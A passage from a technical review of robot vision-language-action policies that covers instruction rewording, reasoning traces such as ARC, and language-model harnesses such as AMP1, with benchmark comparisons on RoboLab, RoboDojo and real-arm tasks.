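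On 12 tasks not used to make the rules, the best type of rulebook raised π0's success rate by only about 4 to 6.5 percentage points. The starting rates were 23% to 26%, so the relative gain was 16% to 27%, depending on the kind of instruction and the model that rewrote it. The test included 363 different phrases from volunteers who had watched a video of each task. On those phrases, rewriting with the rules did about 6% to 11% better than rewriting without them. For π0.5, rewriting with the rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its last stage of training and made no difference on the others.

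Most of π0.5's gain came from a few substitutions. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" added 45 points, but only about nine of the 200 test phrases contained those words. A rule that helps one policy may harm another. For instance, adding a colour helped π0 with unfamiliar nouns but never helped π0.5.

Another approach is to try several wordings at once. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* using OpenVLA, which had trained on only one phrasing of each LIBERO task. On the Spatial suite, rewording the instruction lowered its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. When the researchers gave it three rewordings at every step and carried out the proposed movement closest to the others, the success rate was 53.2%, not clearly better than with one rewording.

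Their explanation is that the rewordings share an error. Write the movement proposed for wording *k* as a* + b_k + ε_k, where a* is the correct movement, b_k is the constant error caused by that wording, and ε_k is random error that averages zero. If the robot carried out the average of *K* proposals, the expected squared error would be

‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖²

More proposals shrink the second term, but they shrink the first only if different wordings cause errors in different directions. In this experiment, most of the loss remained. Voting among four random samples for a single rewording raised success to 58.0%, which fits the formula because those samples share one b_k and differ only in random error.

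Retraining worked much better. Li, Tan and colleagues trained OpenVLA for about another hour on the same demonstrations, labelled with 210 rewordings. Its success rate on reworded instructions rose to 83.6%. The same amount of training on the original phrases reached only 50.8%, so the improvement came from the new wordings, not the extra training.

To check that the retrained policy had not simply stopped using the words, the researchers gave it the instruction for a different task and measured

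(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

The share of success that depends on the instruction was 97% for OpenVLA both before and after retraining, so the policy still used the words. For OpenVLA-OFT, it was 2% on the Object suite and 100% on the Goal suite. Rewording the instruction clearly hurt both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on Goal, where they lost 10.4 and 7.2 points respectively.

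One limitation is that language models wrote all the rewordings, and a researcher who checked them judged that 32% changed the task. Without these, every measured loss stayed within its original margin of error.

### Absent understanding or unused understanding

A VLA that takes the wrong block may have lost its base VLM's knowledge during robot training. The repair would then be to preserve or restore that knowledge. Alternatively, the knowledge may still be there but not influence the movement, and the repair would be to connect it to the choice of object.

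*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tests for lost knowledge using a movement that should be easy for policies. The robot sees two pictures on a table and answers a question by placing a cube on one of them. There are 1,720 questions in 12 categories, and each appears twice with the pictures swapped, so a policy that always chooses the same side scores 50%.

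Most of the seven VLAs did well on colour, with success rates between 86% and 91%, and several did well on shape. In most other categories they were close to 50%. Magma was the main exception, with 94% on recognising celebrities and 88% on public signs. No policy was reliably better than chance at counting.

The comparison with the base VLMs suggests that OpenVLA lost some of its base model's abilities. Prismatic, the VLM inside OpenVLA, scored 99% on celebrities and 96% on telling the time, while OpenVLA scored 50% and 49%. Prismatic scored only 52% on counting, so OpenVLA had little ability to lose there. However, the VLMs had an easier task, because they only had to report whether they could see a named picture and where it was.

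The comparison can't show whether π0 lost any of the knowledge in its base model, PaliGemma, which scored about 50% in every category. On colour, PaliGemma scored 47% and π0 scored 86%. PaliGemma is very unlikely to contain less knowledge of colour than the policy made from it, so the question format probably lowered its scores.

Kachaev and colleagues also tested whether the policies' internal signals contained the right answer. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct picture from that layer's signals. In π0, accuracy reached 65.0% in the best layer of the VLM part and 55.4% in the best layer of the action part, with chance at 50%. For Magma, the figures were 75.2% and 72.6%. So π0 had some information about the answer, but it faded before it could guide the movement. Even 65% is far from reliable, though, so much of the information π0 needed may never have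 been there in a form that a simple classifier could find.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss by asking π0.5 ordinary questions about images. π0.5 scored 8.2%, compared with 53.8% for PaliGemma. Its answers were often broken fragments that still contained relevant words, such as "Kitchen pan", so part of the loss is in forming answers rather than recognising what is in the picture.

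They then combined the two models without retraining either. They subtracted PaliGemma's parameters from π0.5's, split the difference into components, and learned how much of each to keep. The combined model scored 48.7% on the image questions and averaged about 90% on three LIBERO suites, compared with 91% for π0.5. One network can therefore hold both abilities. But the knowledge came from PaliGemma, so the result doesn't show that π0.5 still had it. LIBERO is a scripted benchmark, so it also can't show whether the arm would use that knowledge.

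Evidence about preventing the loss is mixed. Kachaev and colleagues found that policies whose robot training included questions about images did better on average, but those policies also differ from the others in other ways. In a direct comparison, Yu and colleagues found that adding such questions to QwenGR00T's training reduced average success from 10.7% to 8.2%.

When rewording an instruction makes a model fail, the better explanation seems to be that the model understands the new wording but doesn't act on it. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that when rewording made three VLAs fail, their predicted movements still contained signs of the correct task. The retrained OpenVLA also succeeded in 83.6% of trials with new phrases that were more conversational than those it had trained on. An hour of training on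 other phrases could hardly have taught it what all the new ones meant, so it probably already knew much of this and needed to learn to act on it.

Policies probably fail for different reasons on instructions that require facts or arithmetic. The model that wrote the right answer but took the wrong block had the answer and failed to act on it. There is no comparable evidence that π0 had the answer, and it may lack both the answer and a way to use it.

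## Stating the goal in words before each action

If a model first rewrote "line these up from cheapest to dearest" as "put the tea to the right of the soap", the policy would only have to follow a plain command. This helps if the text is right and the policy acts on it. In *RoboSemanticBench*, the model that wrote its answer before moving usually got the answer right but didn't act on it.

With *r* for the intermediate text, the policy becomes

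π(a | h, g) = Σ π(a | h, g, r) · q(r | h, g)

where the sum runs over every possible text and *q* is the probability of writing it, though in practice the robot uses one text at a time. Unlike in π0.5, the instruction *g* stays in the movement factor. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026), which describes a policy of this kind, keeps the instruction in case the text is incomplete.

### Labels, descriptions and reasons

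The shortest useful text is a *subtask label*, such as π0.5's "pick up the plate", which identifies only the next step. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) contrasts the label "Grasp pot-lid" with a sentence of reasoning for the same step, which describes lining up the gripper with the lid's handle and closing the gripper firmly.

Embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT), a method from 2024, has the policy write much more before it moves. According to the Stanford AI Lab, this style of reasoning usually has the model list the position of each visible object, write a plan, describe what it could do with the objects and locate the gripper at every step. Generating all this text takes a lot of computation, and much of the text is irrelevant to the next movement.

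Such text can help even if the robot never reads it. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) tested several explanations for the benefit and found that learning to write the reasoning improves a policy's internal signals, while attending to the text helps the policy use them. Two training methods based on these findings ran three times as fast as standard robot reasoning.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues wanted text that the policy would use. They fine-tuned π0.5 on subtask labels and on ECoT-style reasoning, then measured how its action expert divided its attention between the images and the text. In both cases it attended mostly to the images. They argue that a policy can often predict a plan or a list of objects from the image and the instruction, so the text adds little information. Their method, ARC, uses *reasoning traces* that explain why the next movement is right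 and what it should change. With these traces, the action expert attended much more to the text.

They acknowledge that attention does not prove that the text affects the robot's behaviour. Their explanation is also incomplete, because an ARC trace must be predictable from the image and instruction too, or no model could write one while the robot is running. One possible difference is that the model that wrote the training traces had a description of the whole demonstration, so a trace could reveal things the policy could not have found in the image, such as which of two equally suitable blocks the person picked up first.

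### The seven parts of a trace

Suppose the four final prices are $9.00 for the soap, $9.50 for the tea, $10.00 for the honey and $10.80 for the tomatoes, and the robot has just put the soap in place. A trace for the next movement could look like this:

| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The facts that matter now | The robot sees the soap at the left end of the row, the tea, honey and tomatoes behind it, and the gripper open and empty. |
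| Cause | Why they matter | The tea costs the least of the goods still to be moved, so it belongs next to the soap. |
| Consequence | What could happen next | If the honey went there instead, the row would be out of order. |
| Effect | The change to bring about | The chosen effect is the tea standing just to the right of the soap. |
| Action | The movement | This implies the robot should lower the open fingers around the tea, grip it and carry it to that place. |
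| Avoid | The main risk | The robot must not push the soap out of line. |
| Completion | Whether the job is done | The task is incomplete, since the tea, honey and tomatoes are not yet in the row. |

The policy receives the sentences as one paragraph, without the names of the parts. The request was about prices, but only the second sentence of the trace mentions cost. A policy that follows the fourth and fifth sentences can build the row even if it hasn't learned what a discount is.

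### Labelling the demonstrations

DROID, a public collection of real-robot demonstrations, contains images, movements and instructions but no reasons. Puthumanaillam and colleagues had language models add them in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro watches the wrist-camera video of a demonstration, writes a detailed account of it and picks out the important frames.
2. GPT-5.5 writes a set of checks for the task, such as whether the pot is visible and whether the gripper is open.
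3. For each chosen frame, GPT-5.5 combines the instruction, the account, the image and the results of the checks into a trace of three to six sentences.

The prompt for the first step tells Gemini to describe what happened, not what the instruction implies. Gemini must not report a clean lift if the gripper first dragged the object across the table. A trace that describes a tidier movement than the recorded one would teach the policy to connect words with the wrong motions.

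The models labelled about 74,740 of the 95,658 demonstrations, or 78%, and most of the others had no usable instruction. The labelling produced about 1.2 million traces, around 16 per labelled demonstration, without any new robot data. The checks are based on the model's interpretation of the images rather than measurements, so the traces can include its mistakes about the scene.

DROID's demonstrations also limit what the traces can teach. A trace can include the reason the marker goes in the pot when the instruction already says to put it there, but the model gets no practice at ranking prices if no demonstration involves ranking them. ARC relies on the trace having the same form for familiar and unfamiliar goals.

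### Training the policy to follow the trace

The action expert in π0.5 turns random numbers into a movement, and ARC keeps the usual training method for this. Let *a* be the demonstrated movement, ε random noise and *u* a noise level between 0 and 1. The training program mixes the two:

x = (1 − u) · a + u · ε

From *x*, the policy has to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. Its prediction is *v*, and the loss is

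L_pred = average of ‖v(x, u | o, g, r) − (ε − a)‖²

If *v* is exactly right, subtracting it from the pure noise ε gives the movement *a*, since ε − (ε − a) = a. The only change from ordinary training is that *v* can now depend on the trace *r*.

Nothing in this loss forces it to. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave the trained π0.5 conflicting traces for the same image, its predicted movements hardly changed. They therefore replaced about 5% of the training traces with ones that contradict the demonstration, each opening with "Do not grasp the" and the name of the target. For these examples they left out L_pred and calculated a rough movement in one step from pure noise, â = ε − v. The penalty is

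L_cf = average of max(0, m − d)²

where *d* is the average absolute difference between â and the demonstrated movement, and the margin *m* is 0.3 on the policy's normalised scale. A movement at a distance of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.04, and one at 0.3 or more incurs none. The total loss is the sum of the two.

The penalty teaches π0.5 to do something different when the trace rules out the demonstrated grasp, but not what to do instead. A useless movement far enough from the demonstration avoids the penalty as well as grasping another object would. Since every contradictory trace opens with the same phrase, the policy could also learn to react to that phrase alone. Showing the policy a trace for the honey in a scene where the demonstrator took the tea would be more convincing, but the training data would then need a demonstration with the honey.

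ARC also works with Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a world action model from NVIDIA. Its language component has 8 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in π0.5. The model already chose different movements when the traces conflicted, and the penalty brought no measurable gain with this model, so the team left it out. They trained the model to write traces as well as read them.

Cosmos3-Nano took far more computing to train than π0.5. π0.5 needed 30,000 steps with eight examples each, on eight graphics processors. Cosmos3-Nano used 128 newer processors for 154 hours, or nearly 20,000 processor-hours. That is much less than building such a model from scratch would take, but more than most university laboratories can manage.

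### Writing traces while the robot runs

When either policy controls the robot, a separate VLM, by default Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes the traces. It receives the instruction and a current image from both an outside camera and a wrist camera, and writes a paragraph of at most 900 characters. The policy sends movement commands 15 times a second without waiting for a new trace, using the latest one that has passed a format check. In one recorded trial, a new trace arrived about once a second.

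Puthumanaillam and colleagues use an outside model because the language components inside the two policies were better at following traces than at writing them. *$R^3$* (2026) reports a similar weakness in open VLMs with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models' reasoning about manipulation was mostly generic steps, and it lost track of progress, failed attempts and the relations between objects.

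The run-time prompt would make the price task unnecessarily hard. It forbids digits and counts, so the VLM can write that the tea is cheaper than the honey but not that it costs $9.50. The team also turned off the VLM's separate reasoning text to save time, so it would have to read the labels, apply the discounts and rank the results without writing out the steps.

The VLM would also have to work out the ranking again for every trace, because no request includes earlier images or traces. If it picked the right next item 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four items in order in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of trials, since the last item involves no choice. Writing the ranking down once and reusing it would avoid these repeated errors, but it would preserve a wrong ranking. Without a written ranking, the VLM would also lose any price whose label no longer faced a camera.

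### Three wordings for the same task

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboLab-120, a simulated test made up of 120 pick-and-place tasks. The test keeps the scene and goal the same but gives the robot a vague, default or specific instruction. If the goal is to put a red bowl in a grey bin, the specific instruction might give both colours, the default one might mention only the bowl and the bin, and the vague one might ask the robot to clear the bowl away.

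The policies train on real DROID recordings and never on the simulated scenes, so they can't pass by memorising layouts, as they can in LIBERO. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 1,200 for each wording. With ten trials, the margin of error for a single task can reach 30 percentage points, but the totals are much more reliable.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues report these success rates, in per cent:

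| Policy | Vague | Default | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 15.2 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| π0.5 with ARC | 45.1 | 45.3 | 45.0 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 20.6 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| Cosmos3-Nano with ARC | 44.9 | 48.8 | 51.2 |

Vague wording lowered π0.5's score by nearly 13 points before ARC and by almost nothing afterwards. For Cosmos3-Nano, the gap between vague and specific wording shrank from 19 points to 6, so the model is still somewhat sensitive to wording.

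ARC also raised π0.5's success rate by 17 points with either the default or the specific wording, where vagueness was not the problem. So more than half of the 30-point gain with vague wording probably came from something other than resolving the vagueness. The traces may help the robot choose the right object, notice a failed grasp or move on to the next step. On MolmoSpaces, a second simulated test, which has nine tasks, ARC raised π0.5's success rate from 17.8% to 45.0% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 39.0% to 57.6%.

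Other systems have since beaten the RoboLab-120 results that Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe as a new state of the art. NVIDIA's leaderboard for the default wording has four entries above ARC's 48.8%. The highest, AMP1, reaches 86.0%, and NVIDIA classes it as an agentic language model, not a VLA or WAM. Three of RoboLab's authors also worked on ARC, though they ran the published test unchanged.

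It is less certain how well RoboLab-120 predicts success on real robots. Yang and colleagues found that it ranked policies in the same order as RoboArena, a test on real hardware. But they compared only four policies, and two rankings of four items would match by chance 1 time in 24.

### Tasks that leave the target unnamed

The vague wordings test whether a policy can cope with less detail, but many RoboLab-120 goals are simple once the robot knows them. So Puthumanaillam and colleagues built RoboLab-Reasoning-50, in which 34 of the 50 tasks don't name the target. Examples are "The plate should only have edible items" and "Put the second tallest object in the bowl". The other 16 name the target but require several steps or a search. Some tasks exclude an object, such as putting all the fruit except the orange into a bowl.

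ARC raised success by 46.8 points for π0.5 and 50.0 points for Cosmos3-Nano, with ten trials per task and 500 per policy. This is the most direct evidence that traces help with implicit goals, and the gains are far too large to be due to chance. But the same team designed the method and the test, so the method is more likely to suit the test.

To find the second tallest object, the robot must rank the objects, as in the price task, but it moves only one and can compare heights without reading. In another task, the robot must reverse a stack of three coloured blocks. The finished scene looks just like the start of the opposite task, so a VLM with no record of the past can't tell the two apart. The test doesn't expose this problem because each trial ends as soon as the robot succeeds.

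The team also recreated some of the tasks on a real arm and ran three trials of each, or roughly 80 per policy. They report 28 tasks, but their detailed list has 27. ARC raised π0.5's success rate by 82.2 percentage points, so π0.5 alone succeeded in at most 17.8% of trials and the ARC version in at least 82.2%.

The policy gained more on hardware than in simulation, which is unusual. The training images all came from real cameras, which may explain part of the difference. The hardware tests also covered only a selection of the full set of tasks. The trials show an improvement on hardware, but there were too few to measure its size precisely.

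### Whether the robot infers the goal

In these experiments, the separate VLM infers the goal. It turns "only edible items" into an instruction to pick up a particular object, and the policy carries that out. The results therefore show that a VLA or WAM can learn to follow an inferred goal given in a suitable form, but not that either policy can infer the goal itself.

This also explains why wording matters so little with ARC. If the VLM interprets both a vague and a specific request correctly, it writes much the same trace for each, so the policy receives similar text. Changing the VLM made little difference to π0.5's success, which suggests that several models can interpret these requests. π0.5 still failed in about 55% of trials with each wording, so most of those failures probably have little to do with vagueness. They could come from a misread scene, an outdated trace or a poor grasp.

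Fine-tuning experiments strengthen the evidence from attention measurements that the policy acts on the traces. Puthumanaillam and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 separately on different parts of the trace. Explaining the situation and describing the movement helped most when combined, while warnings about what to avoid were useful within a full trace but not necessarily alone. Fine-tuning the whole model also worked better than training only the part that produces movements. The researchers suggest that the VLM's existing signals don't distinguish the situations that call for different movements, so the VLM has to change too.

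In a test with Cosmos3-Nano of whether extra training could explain the gains, fine-tuning with traces took about 2,500 updates to reach the success rate that fine-tuning without them reached after 10,000. π0.5 with ARC could also match the original π0.5 while refining each movement in one step instead of ten, perhaps because a clearer goal leaves fewer movements to choose between. Using fewer steps makes the policy faster, but the separate VLM adds computation and memory.

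ARC's software can run the policy with one fixed paragraph directing it to approach the task object. The success rate in that mode would help separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the training, by showing how much the trained policy achieves without a useful trace. Swapping in a trace for another object, and counting how often the robot picks up each object, would test whether the robot follows the trace or the person's instruction.

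A policy that follows the trace closely also follows its errors. If the VLM misreads the honey's discount, such a policy will put the honey in the wrong place, whereas one that ignores the trace might put it in the right place by luck. The format check can reject a paragraph that contains a digit, but it can't detect a false statement. Puthumanaillam and colleagues list errors in the trace, hidden objects and outdated traces among ARC's limitations.

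### Changing the policy's training instead

If the policy can't follow a VLM's commands, one remedy is to restrict the VLM's language. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the VLM a description of the commands in the policy's training data, so that it writes subtasks in the same style. This resembles Watts and Cui's rewriting rules and needs no retraining, but the VLM can't express anything that the policy's training left out.

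*Steerable policies* partly remove that limit by training the policy on more kinds of command. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), each subtask in the training data typically comes with more than five different commands. A VLM reasons about the scene and then picks a command for the policy. As in ARC, the VLM does the inference, and the training makes the policy better at following the result. But ARC trains the policy on one detailed format that includes reasons, rather than on several kinds of command.

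The separate model may also be unnecessary. *$R^3$* trains a VLM on expert reasoning before applying reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. The examples include failed attempts because these still contain partial progress, mistakes and recoveries. *Thinking in Text and Images* goes further and has the policy itself write a complete plan from the first image, with pictures of the intermediate stages. The robot keeps this plan for the whole task. That would prevent the ranking of the four goods from changing halfway through, but the plan can't include a price that only becomes visible later.

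A different approach keeps the person's words and changes where they enter the policy. As described earlier, *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* found signs of the correct task in the movements of policies that failed on reworded instructions. To locate the fault, the researchers ran a small policy, VLA-Adapter, on an original instruction and a rewording in the same scene. They replaced the signal from the rewording with the one from the original just before the last block of the network that produces movements. Success rose from 60% to 96%, so the information about the task was still present, but the last block used it incorrectly.

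The location of the fault varies by policy. According to 机器之心's *反击VLA中「L」无用论* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work, replacing the signal at a single layer closed 96.8% of the gap between the predicted movements in VLA-Adapter, but at most about 10.5% in SmolVLA, another small policy, and 31.3% in π0.5. SmolVLA and π0.5 mix words and images over many layers, so repairing one layer isn't enough.

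VLA-Adapter struggled with reworded instructions partly because it processed the words together with a changing image. When the researchers gave its language branch a fixed dummy image, while the rest of the policy still received images of the real scene, success on these instructions rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. Their method, GSR, encodes the instruction with a separate text model, T5, which receives no image, and trains a newly initialised action network to combine the result with the camera images.

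The policies were trained only on the original instructions of LIBERO's Goal suite, then tested in 4,092 trials with new wordings. GSR raised VLA-Adapter's success rate from 46.8% to 70.9% and SmolVLA's from 4.5% to 49.1%. Adding T5 without the other changes raised them only to 47.3% and 13.5%, so the benefit did not come simply from adding a second language model.

π0.5 gained just two points, from 73.6% to 75.6%. It kept its own language input alongside T5, and that input still did nearly all the work. Giving its original language component the wrong instruction cut success to 2.9%, while giving T5 the wrong one left it at 74.0%.

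GSR addresses reworded instructions but not implicit goals. T5 can encode "cheapest to dearest" reliably however the person phrases it, but its input doesn't include the price labels, so the rest of the policy would still have to read them and work out which item comes first.

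## General-purpose language models in control of the robot

In the systems that write reasoning traces, one model infers that the tea comes next and another closes the gripper around it, but the second may not act on what the first wrote. A general-purpose model that controls the arm directly does both jobs, which removes the handover. It can still misread a label, misjudge the tea's position or knock over the soap.

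### One pass through the loop

The model needs software, called a *harness*, that supplies camera images and carries out its commands. AMP1, the harness that Bagherieh and colleagues built at Apple, consists mainly of a Python interpreter, which runs the code the model writes, and a library of functions for looking, measuring and moving. The standard version has no function for grasping or placing an object, so the model has to write its own in every trial.

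One of the team's real-robot tasks is "Put all the tools except the hammer in the right bin". "Right" could mean "correct", but the team lists the task among those that involve spatial reasoning, so it presumably means the bin on the right. One pass through the loop, for a single screwdriver, would go roughly like this:

1. The model runs code that reads the instruction and displays the camera images. The harness combines the depth measurements into a cloud of points and splits the cloud into objects.
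2. The model compares those objects with the images. If the screwdriver touches the pliers, the harness may have merged the two, and the model can separate them again.
3. The model decides what to move. The harness labels objects only by colour and size, so the model has to recognise from the images which of them are tools and which tool is the hammer.
4. The model writes a path for the gripper as a series of waypoints. Each waypoint gives a position and angle, an arrival time, and whether the fingers are open or closed.
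5. The harness calculates the joint angles. It refuses the path if a point is out of reach or a joint would have to move too fast, and reports the reason so that the model can repair the path. Otherwise the arm moves.
6. The model looks at the scene again. If the screwdriver has slipped, it works out why and tries another grasp. If the screwdriver is in the bin, it goes on to the next tool.

Between waypoints, the harness fills in the motion. If p₁ and p₂ are successive positions and *u* is the fraction of the time between them that has passed, the gripper's position is

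p = p₁ + σ(u) · (p₂ − p₁)

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The usual formula for such a curve is σ(u) = 10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵, which means that after a tenth of the time the gripper has covered less than 1% of the distance. This is how a model that takes many seconds to respond can control an arm that needs new joint positions 15 times a second. The drawback is that the model can't change a path while the arm is following it.

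The loop also lets the model search for information missing from the first images. When AMP1 was asked to put a yellow block in a bowl but no block was visible to the cameras, it inferred that the block was probably under an upturned green mug. It moved the mug and found the block behind it. A robot would need to do the same kind of search to read a price label that faces away from the cameras.

Astranomy, another harness, from NVIDIA, has the model choose one small movement at a time and doesn't let it write code. With GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded in 74.8% of trials on RoboLab-120, the simulated test with vague, default and specific wordings. With Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 25.3% of trials on 30 of the tasks, while AMP1 with the same model reached 84.7% on the same 30. A low score with one harness therefore doesn't show that a model can't do a task, because the model may succeed with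 a different harness.

### How much the wording and the images matter

On RoboLab-120, the wording of instructions had little effect on AMP1's success rate. With Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded in 84.0% of trials with vague instructions, 85.6% with default ones and 87.1% with specific ones. With Opus 5.5, the rates were 79.8%, 82.8% and 82.8%. π0.5 with reasoning traces was also insensitive to wording, but it succeeded in only about 45% of trials. FLUX 3 Action, a world action model from Black Forest Labs, fell from 42.9% with default instructions to 28.4% with vague ones.

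With the default wording, Argon failed 173 of 1,200 trials. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute 77 of these failures to objects that an ordinary two-fingered gripper can't easily hold, and 44 to a checking program that rejected correct arrangements. The model might have avoided the other 52. This breakdown is approximate, because the researchers were judging their own system and because Argon succeeded about half the time on some of the affected tasks. On the 95 tasks without gripper or checker problems, the success rate was 96.2%.

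In the same harness, 13 models scored from 12.8% (the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) to 85.6% (Argon). Ready-made routines for grasping and placing raised the weakest model's score by 17.6 points but lowered the scores of the four strongest by up to 7.5 points. The team thinks the strong models did worse because the routines retry failed grasps internally and report only whether they succeeded, so the models can't see what went wrong.

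Other experiments gave the model less information about the scene. Without depth measurements, camera calibration or the harness's list of objects, Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 75.8% of trials, though it needed 53.5 calls to the model per trial instead of 34.8. The success rate of Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, fell from 51.6% to 10.7%. In the most restrictive version, the controlling model saw no images, and a second copy of the model described them in words. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 36.8% of these trials. A verbal description can identify the tea as the next item but can hardly convey whether the fingers are lined up with the packet.

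### Twelve tasks on a real arm

The hardware trials compared AMP1, running Opus 5.5, with π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action on 12 tasks, with nine trials of each. The table shows successes for six of these tasks and AMP1's average time in successful trials.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1's time (s) | Reasoning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and banana into the bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 182 | 138 |
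| All the red things into the grey bin | 5 | 7 | 9 | 192 | 146 |
| Canned foods into the bin | 2 | 7 | 9 | 208 | 154 |
| All the tools except the hammer into the right bin | 3 | 2 | 9 | 403 | 301 |
| Cups nested inside the largest cup | 1 | 3 | 9 | 262 | 188 |
| Bowl onto the plate | 2 | 0 | 7 | 484 | 410 |
| All 12 tasks (108 trials) | 30 | 49 | 104 | 280 | 211 |

All three systems succeeded every time with the cube and the banana, which are both named in the instruction. The two trained policies did much worse when they had to pick out a category, leave something out or compare sizes. They sometimes grasped the hammer, which they had been instructed to leave. Some of the other tasks were also hard to carry out. In "Bowl onto the plate", the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip, so AMP1 once slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

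AMP1 failed four trials. In two, cubes missed the plate during pouring, and in the other two a bowl rolled off the table. None of the four involved choosing the wrong object.

The headline comparison favours AMP1 because it could clear the error and continue when a collision stopped the arm, while the other two policies' trials ended there. Without this advantage, AMP1 succeeded in 94 of the 108 trials. It still had far fewer failures, with 14 against 78 for π0.5 and 59 for FLUX 3 Action, but these counts reduce its published improvement factors of 20 and 15 to about 5.6 and 4.2.

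One demonstration is similar to ranking objects by price. Someone asked AMP1 to arrange corner brackets by weight, with the heaviest on the right. Weight isn't visible in a camera image, so AMP1 compared the brackets using a balance on the table. The instruction gave the sorting rule and the direction, but the model had to find a way to measure weight. The demonstration was a selected highlight rather than one of the counted trials, so it shows that AMP1 can do such a task but not how often it succeeds.

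### RoboDojo with the rules written out

On RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded in 26.4% of trials at the first attempt. After practising each task, it scored 84.1% on new layouts, compared with 68.9% for Q0-Preview, the best entry on the public leaderboard. These scores average the success rates of the five groups of tasks. Averaged the same way, the scores in the original test were 6.9% for π0.5 and 76.0% for the human operators.

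AMP1 must have scored at least 20.5% on the Open tasks, where the best specialised policy scored 1.7%. Its published average across the five task groups is 84.1%, so its five scores add up to 420.5, and the other four groups can contribute at most 400. Without a separate Open score, the average doesn't show whether the model solved the Open tasks.

However, the model received much more help than a person's request would provide. Each instruction came with a "recipe" that described the scene and included a scoring rubric. RoboDojo's developers had used the same inputs when they tested GPT-6 Astra. For the price row, a rubric might state that the cheapest item goes on the left and that discounts count. The model would then have little to infer once it had read the labels and done the sums. A recipe can therefore bring the uncertainty described earlier close to zero before the model sees the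 scene.

Four tasks had further notes. For copying a sorting order, the note told the robot to hold still during the demonstration and then repeat what it had seen. For picking an object from a conveyor, the note explained that the belt doesn't stop, so the gripper has to aim at where the object will be.

The effect of practice also needs careful interpretation, because the model could have had as many as 240 attempts at an Open task, for which the specialised policies had no training examples. In each practice run, the model could try a task up to 48 times on different layouts, and after each attempt it learned whether it had succeeded. It kept notes and code in a folder for later attempts, while its parameters stayed fixed. Bagherieh and colleagues ran the practice five times for each task and kept the best result, which they chose on a separate set of layouts.

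Practice can reveal part of the goal. In a task based on mahjong, the robot must take a tile and stand it at the end of a row. The scoring program also requires the tile to be the right way up, but the model wasn't told this. After one attempt failed and another succeeded, the model enlarged the last image from each and noticed that the red symbol was at the top in one and at the bottom in the other. Its success rate rose from 10% to 100%, though it also learned a useful trick about when to open the gripper. The neighbouring tiles were all the right way up, which was a clue to the requirement from the start.

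Most of the improvement probably came more from learning to use the cameras and arms than from learning the tasks' goals. In a second experiment, the model attempted each of the 42 tasks once and kept only general lessons about the robot. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last 12 rose from 24% to 47%. It hadn't yet seen those 12 tasks, so it couldn't have learned their goals. After all 42 tasks, its overall success rate was 57.6%.

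### Abacuses, pots and washing machines

These results suggest that the best general-purpose models infer goals well and fail mainly at movement. Three other evaluations from autumn 2026 partly support this.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes AA-Robotics-Sim, a test with a simulated humanoid robot that has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It follows AA-Robotics, an earlier preview with real arms. For each of ten tasks, a model practises five times, keeps only the files it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. Partial progress earns partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 trials. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 full successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41.

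In three of the tasks, the robot must first work out an answer: the checkmate in a chess position, the sum on an abacus, or the keys for a melody. The abacus is a simple implicit-goal task because the robot must see the number already there to know which arrangement of beads "add this number" calls for. GPT-6.2 Astra got every abacus and melody right. Loading a washing machine requires no such reasoning, yet no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the drum. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts. All ten instructions are clear, so the results don't measure how the models would handle a vague request such as "deal with the laundry".

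RoboColiseum, a simulated test, shows a similar division. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese press report, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, practically a tie. The test also included GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The general-purpose models beat specialised policies on following instructions and on spatial understanding. But Paimon, a specialised policy, beat all four on general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

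One case from that test doesn't fit neatly on either side of the division. A model recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the tester added a hint to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot with both hands. The arms could make the movement, and the web text used to train the model presumably described many pots with handles. The model had trouble applying that knowledge when choosing a grasp, much as a VLA can write the right answer and then reach for the wrong block.

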